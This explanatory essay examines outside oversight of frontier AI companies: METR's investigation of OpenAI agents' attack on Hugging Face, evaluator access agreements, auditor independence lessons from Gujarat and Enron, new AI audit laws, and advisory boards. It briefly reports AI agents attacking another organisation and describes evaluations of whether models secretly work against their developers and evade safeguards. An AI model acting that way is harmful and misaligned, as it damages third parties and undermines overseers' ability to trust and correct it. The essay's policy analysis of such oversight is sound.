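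All four companies stayed, although the conclusion must have been unwelcome to most of them. The right to leave evidently didn't prevent all bad news from coming out, though it might have prevented some. Readers can allow for that possibility because METR disclosed it, but they can't tell how much to allow.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR called for a regular process for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log them systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

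OpenAI let in three outside evaluators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they would have written their report without the more complete set.

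Each of the three investigators would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute to get through all 70,000 from the agents in six eight-hour days. They instead gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

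That doesn't make the main findings wrong. A researcher can check an important quotation by hand once an AI agent has found it, but it's much harder to check for what the agent overlooked. The report is therefore better evidence of what agents did than of what they didn't do.

The investigation was also limited to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, as METR states at the top of the report, so it left out the warning signs of late May. The investigators could explain a great deal about what the agents did, but it wasn't their job to find out who at OpenAI had known about the earlier trouble or why testing continued.

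OpenAI redacted some private information. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators did change the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced their drafting and redactions. That worry seems reasonable for someone who hopes to investigate the next incident, and it's also a reason for readers to want investigators who don't depend on a company's invitation.

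### From the September pledges to the October talks

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, who should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's, and the company soon promised them "editorial independence". At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but didn't explain how evaluators should work.

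More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators, at a minimum, control their own findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Anthropic and OpenAI apparently offered evaluators less freedom in private talks than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

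The companies were worried about leaks, since an evaluator might later work for a competitor or be easier to hack than the developer. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and giving only a small group access to the most sensitive. But METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

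Negotiators discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, and having company staff watch the evaluators at work. Barring evaluators from working at two developers would reduce leaks, but it would also leave them knowing less, since someone who has seen two companies' safeguards can more easily tell when one company's are unusually weak. Having staff watch seems worse to me as a general rule for interviews, because few employees will criticise their managers with a colleague in the room.

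### What METR asked for and what Anthropic agreed to

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. CNA reported that it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted evaluators to have, ideally, the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the model's training code. It also proposed a broad search for the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do.

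The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

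This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
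- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. In October METR was the only one.

METR reviewed two other sections of the August risk report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and the one on automated AI research on 5 November.

Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety. METR asked in its 2025 checklist whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between one piece of text and the next, because a model that did might do complex reasoning without writing it down. The answer depends partly on the architecture, so METR will presumably have to keep relying on what Anthropic tells it. Even this agreement therefore falls short of level 3, where auditors can examine everything.

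Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The access may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds methods for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The newsletter by thezvi quotes the announcements at length. The table compares the main terms of these agreements with those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

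| Agreement | Staff and time | Scope | Access to systems and people | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Much like the company's risk assessment teams; staff encouraged to talk | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
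| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Samples of the model at different stages, its work and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety documents; approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
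| OpenAI and Goodfire | A group of embedded researchers | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The agreements are useful but cover much less than METR had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote about METR's first assessment, which concerns a single training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Even a perfect assessment could miss the worst behaviour if that behaviour occurred in a different run.

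Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than a review. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from an assessment intended mainly for the company.

Apollo's rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive than they first appear. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but not that the team had switched off a monitor. Under the terms Anthropic announced, Anthropic could prevent METR from publishing a similar finding only if it fell into one of the narrow categories for redaction.

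Apollo's rule is defensible, because engineers can be mistaken and a published rumour could unfairly damage a company. But the rule also gives OpenAI a reason not to confirm things that are true and embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues have a partial remedy, borrowed from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. An evaluator could do the same when a company won't confirm a statement and doesn't explain why.

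### Is this the access of an employee?

OpenAI's critics think it broke Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat.

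The restriction on contact between staff and evaluators may be the most damaging. Suppose ten of a company's 2,000 technical staff know about a problem, and an evaluator interviews 40 of the 2,000 at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about the problem is about 18 percent. The evaluator is much more likely to hear about it if one of the ten comes forward, but they may decide not to if they learn that the company has to join the conversation.

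OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

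There is no agreed standard, and "employee-like access" is vague because many employees can't see most of what their company does. On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, continuous access to internal messages about safety belongs to level 3, so an evaluator could do respectable work at level 2 without access to Slack. But Altman compared evaluators to employees rather than promising to meet a technical standard, and employees don't normally need approval before they discuss their work with a colleague. Anthropic had made the comparison precise a month earlier by naming the teams whose access METR would share.

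thezvi welcomed the agreements and still concluded that they fell well short of the promise. He noted that OpenAI had linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. That may be right, since the accord asks for so little detail that much weaker arrangements could also satisfy it.

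He also pointed out that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Half of the example conclusion for level 2 is that the company followed its release rules for a particular model, and their work leaves that out. The assessment Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 would come closer to covering it, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

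## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

OpenAI chose the four evaluators it announced in November, agreed with each of them what to examine, and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic chose METR. People call reviews like these independent, but the word covers at least six separate questions:

- Selection: who chooses the reviewer?
- Payment: who pays, and does the amount depend on the findings?
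- Dismissal: who can end the work early?
- Future business: does the reviewer hope for more work from the same company?
- Staff movement: do reviewers go on to jobs at the company, or come from them?
- Scope: who decides which models, records and questions the review covers?

A reviewer can be independent in one of these respects but not another. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. But after the Hugging Face attack, the investigators worried about deterring future invitations, which gave OpenAI some influence over their report even without a fee.

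### An experiment with factory auditors

A two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, in western India, provides some of the best evidence on whether reviewers' reports depend on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

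The rules looked fairly strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

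The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
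3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were in each group.

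| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. An auditor inventing a number would probably choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The new system greatly reduced false reports but didn't eliminate them.

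Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories in the new system. So the improvement can't just come from more honest firms joining the new system. Firms that could write accurate reports apparently had little reason to do so for a client who could hire someone else.

About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. However, the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

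The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Moderate polluters mostly carried on as before because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

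### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't answer this, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. With only 473 factories, the researchers couldn't test each part separately and get meaningful results.

The study does offer weaker evidence about two of the parts. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, though something else might have changed at the same time. And after an unexpected repeat check on an auditor's work at a factory under the old system, that auditor's later reports on factories under that system became more accurate.

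There are also good theoretical reasons to think each part needs the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If somebody checks their work but factories choose them, a reputation for leniency still wins business. And random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

### Would it work for AI?

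Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI differs from the Gujarat audits in at least three ways that matter.

The first is the number of firms. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the 473 factories. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the handful of frontier developers, and these evaluators have different skills. Apollo looks for deception, for example, and SecureBio knows about biological weapons. An authority that needed a specialist in one of these subjects might find only one or two candidates without a conflict of interest, which would leave little room for random assignment.

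Having few developers and evaluators also changes how much each side depends on the other. An evaluator with three equal clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with 2.5 percent for an auditor with 40. But a developer with only three evaluators to choose from can't easily look for a lenient one, and a well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think that markets with few auditors give better incentives, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

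The second difference is the time it takes to learn about a client. A pollution auditor can measure a chimney in a day, while an evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models. Changing evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing, and AI evaluation would probably benefit from them too.

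Finally, a second engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring again with the same instrument, but no instrument measures the risk of a catastrophe. METR got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from the same set of attempts. A repeat check could still catch an evaluator that skipped tests, misreported scores or ignored what an engineer told it. It would help much less in deciding whether an honest evaluator's judgement was right.

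Outside review of AI developers could adopt some parts of the Gujarat system more easily than others. A central fund and spot checks look feasible even with few evaluators. Random assignment is harder, but its main benefit may come from taking the choice of reviewer away from the developer, and an authority could do that by picking the reviewer itself.

### Company accounts after Enron

American accounting has had the same problem for longer. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Andersen could have lost both sets of fees if it had audited Enron honestly.

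The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed several parts of the relationship:

- A committee of independent directors, and not the company's managers, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- An audit firm can't sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of its financial systems.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years.
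- A new nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year.

Companies still pay their auditors and can keep the same firm for decades. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

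The board's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The failure rate across all audits is lower, because inspectors choose many audits because they consider them risky. A badly supported opinion can also turn out to be correct. But it is surprising that these failures are still so common after two decades of inspections, and without inspections outsiders would hardly know about them.

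Inspectors can be compromised too. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because it had hired people from the board that inspects its audits and used confidential information about which audits the board was going to inspect. Rules on staff movement therefore need to cover the people who inspect auditors as well as the auditors.

### Who picks the auditor under the new AI rules?

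Four sets of rules from 2025 and 2026 cover outside review of AI developers. In all four, the developer chooses the reviewer, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who checks the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| US company accounts | A committee of the company's board | The company | A national oversight board |
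| White House Accord | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| Illinois (SB 315) | The developer | The developer | Apparently no dedicated body; state officials receive the report |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | A state agency |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Presumably the developer | The AI Office can examine the results and order its own evaluation |

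Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls should monitor models during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

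This resembles the structure of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it has no inspectors and lacks the force of law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't settle who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, which is close to what the post-Enron rules forbid. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but she seems right about the gap.

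Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI that requires developers to hire an auditor. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

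The Illinois duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law.

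Under the Illinois bill, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to state officials, according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

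These rules are useful, especially the one on unredacted documents. But even if an auditor's fee can't depend on the result, its future income still does if the developer can replace it after a bad report. Gujarat's old system had this weakness, even with a limit on consecutive years with the same client.

The developer also has some control over the audit's scope, since much of it covers whether the company followed its own safety framework, however vague that is.

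California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. The text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these auditors charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but not fees that depend on the findings. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an auditor, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

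SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still hire one, partly because a court can consider the audit as evidence if somebody sues over harm from the model, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

AB 1405 applies to a broader group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those on a public register may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

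An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

California will have a register of auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but apparently has no register. The two measures would work better together. Even then, California's agency would probably rely on complaints to find bad audits. The developer and its auditor are best placed to complain, but both may be happy with a lenient audit. Routinely rechecking audits would deal with this better.

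The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that wants to use it has little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

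EU rules, unlike the American ones, let the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A developer that chooses a friendly evaluator therefore risks a second evaluation by someone it didn't choose.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers instead answer to a common body. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. The body would test the most capable models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

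The government would oversee the body, and the industry would pay for most of it. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would staff it. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Hassabis as saying the body would need the funding to attract excellent researchers and pay for a lot of computing.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then began to discuss the idea in private, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the talks were going ahead with or without the Trump administration, although the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly considered a similar agency under the SEC. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,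 promised more news about standards within months. Two weeks later, the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but that agreement doesn't create a body that can test a model and reject it.

Not everyone in the industry wants one. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies disagree on what the standards should be.

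There's a good case for a common body, which could start work before Congress passes a law and would know the technology. If every developer had to pass the same tests, a careful one would have less reason to fear that its rivals were skipping them. An evaluator working for OpenAI may also lose its client if it fails a model, whereas a body with common funding could fail the same model and still receive dues from Google and Anthropic.

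But common funding protects an industry body only from pressure by a single member. If all the members want easy tests, they can press for them together. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and wrote the rules, and the factories had no say in either. An industry body would be similarly independent only if the law fixed the companies' contributions and someone other than the companies appointed its leaders.

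Smaller developers worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked whose interests the rules would protect. Cohere scored lowest in the December 2025 study of safety frameworks, so it might find strict standards expensive to meet. Even so, a few large companies could easily write standards that suit their own methods and call them safety rules.

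The talks also create legal risks. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A body set up by Congress and supervised by a public agency would be easier to defend than a private agreement among competitors.

FINRA has that kind of legal backing. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to it, the SEC approves its rules, and a broker it expels loses the right to do business. If the AI companies set up a body without a law behind it, Meta could stay out and any member could leave after a bad result. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour unless something also makes the company fix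 them. The Gujarat audits support her point, since moderate polluters there could ignore an honest audit with little consequence.

Elon Musk has suggested that the leading companies, including three or four Chinese developers, test each other's models before release. A rival would have the necessary skill and no wish to understate a model's faults. But it could exaggerate the faults to delay a competitor, or use the tests to learn secrets. Two companies that test each other every few months might also soon find it convenient to be lenient with each other.

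## What can an advisory panel achieve?

An advisory panel can object to a decision but can't stop it. It can still change what happens, in four main ways:

- Expertise. The panel notices a danger that the company's staff missed. For this to work, the company has to ask before it has spent too much to turn back, share its evidence and want to know the answer.
- A public record. The panel publishes its advice, and a legislator, judge or customer uses it later. The panel has to be free to publish, and its advice has to be specific.
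- The cost of refusal. Executives who reject public advice will get more of the blame if things go badly. This matters only if people who can hurt the company know about the advice.
- Support for dissenters. An engineer who has argued alone against a launch can point to outside experts who agree. Staff have to hear the advice while there is still time to use it.

Expertise can work in secret, but the other three depend on more people hearing the advice than the executives who asked for it.

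A panel can also make things worse. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the panel to do it. That would be dangerous if a part-time panel had time only for a quick check.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it on 4 April, before it had met. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight members, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

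Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and member of Google's advisory council ATEAC, later described Google's plans for it (*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, 2019). Google was going to show the council its draft policy on face recognition and spend a whole day hearing criticism of it. Google would also have published a summary of the year's discussions, and members could have shared general lessons. The council couldn't have blocked anything, because Google never meant it to have executive control.

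Bryson thinks the council would have given well-informed criticism and that its loss left people less safe. That may be true, but the council never gave any advice, so Google's willingness to listen was never tested. The council's failure shows how fragile a panel is when the company chooses every member and can dissolve it in a day. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* suggested that Google may have picked some members to appease its right-wing critics. Google could have answered that suspicion more easily if someone else had made the appointments.

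### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells body cameras and Tasers (electric shock weapons) to police forces. Its ethics board lasted from 2018 to 2022 and had much better access than most company panels. In its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board said Axon had always provided the information it asked for. Axon had also promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and employees could take concerns to a board member who served as ombudsperson. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

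The panel members' confidentiality agreements let them discuss a technology only once Axon had made it public, so what they learned about products that never reached the market stayed secret.

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. But Axon had told the board that nobody at the company was working on a product to match faces, so it probably gave up little at the time by agreeing. By December 2025 the company was testing face recognition cameras in the Canadian city of Edmonton, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Former board members also credit the board with a bigger concession, Axon's withdrawal of a new tool that collected data from social media (Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022)).

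A bigger test came when Axon wanted to put Tasers on drones. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how Axon's advisory board spent more than a year on the idea. The board considered only a small trial in which police would use the drone in place of a gun, and it designed strict safeguards, including a lock that only a supervisor could release. It then voted eight to four against even that trial. The majority doubted that police forces would follow the rules.

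Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools. The board had never evaluated that use. Axon told members about the plan shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with the company to wait. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drones could save lives and the public should be part of the discussion. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

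The resignations and the publicity around them apparently achieved what the vote had not. But members can resign only once, and in 2023, with most of its former critics gone, Axon bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The former members were free to publish a report on the Taser-armed drones only because Axon had already announced them. If Axon had ignored the vote and continued without an announcement, they could not have spoken publicly about the project.

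### Nuclear reactors

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has its legal position because a government agency ignored its advice. In 1956 a group of electricity companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The agency granted a construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's report from the public.

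The committee's advice failed to persuade the agency, which tried to hide it. Members of Congress were furious when they found out. In response, Congress made the committee permanent in 1957, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and required its reports to be public.

The committee still can't refuse a licence. But an applicant has to wait for its report, so an unanswered question causes delay and costs money. In the mid-1960s the committee pressed for better protection against the loss of a reactor's cooling water, and manufacturers improved their emergency cooling systems. An advisory panel has some of the power of a veto, at least for a few months, if applicants can't bypass it.

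On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires. The order also told the committee to focus on novel or noteworthy questions. There's a reasonable case for that focus, because a tenth reactor of a familiar design may not need much fresh advice. The duty to consult the committee survived because it is set by statute, which a president can't repeal. But the committee's right to see every application is much less useful if it lacks the time or staff to study them.

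### Recombinant DNA and gene therapy

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when scientists had just learned to combine genes from different organisms and feared that doing so might create dangerous microbes. The committee helped write the safety rules that the NIH issued in 1976, and over the following years it advised relaxing them as those fears faded. Its advice was harder to dismiss because it did not always ask for more caution.

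The advice of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee carried weight because institutions that broke the rules could lose NIH funding. The committee later also reviewed experiments in human gene therapy, at meetings open to the public. Until 1997, researchers who depended on NIH money needed the committee's review and the NIH director's approval before they could start these experiments.

Researchers can accept a panel's advice and later reverse course without the panel's knowledge, as happened after one of those reviews. In 1995 the committee considered a University of Pennsylvania trial that would use a modified virus to treat a liver disease. Members worried about injecting the virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to inject it elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later had them return to the original route, and nobody told the committee.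 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in the trial in 1999. Nobody knows whether the route agreed with the committee would have saved him.

After his death, the NIH asked researchers about similar trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required prompt reporting, but the researchers had reported only 39 of these promptly. The committee had been advising on new trials while knowing little about what had gone wrong in earlier ones. In 2019 the NIH ended its reviews of individual trials, which by then largely duplicated the FDA's work, and gave the committee a new name and a broader remit.

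### The FDA's committees

The FDA's own advisory committees offer something the other panels can't, which is hundreds of recorded votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 percent. For new drugs, the result depends on when one looks:

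| | Favourable vote, FDA approved | Unfavourable vote, FDA didn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| By 30 November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second row leaves out eight votes that later votes replaced. The FDA eventually approved nearly every drug its advisers supported and a third of those they opposed. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review it.

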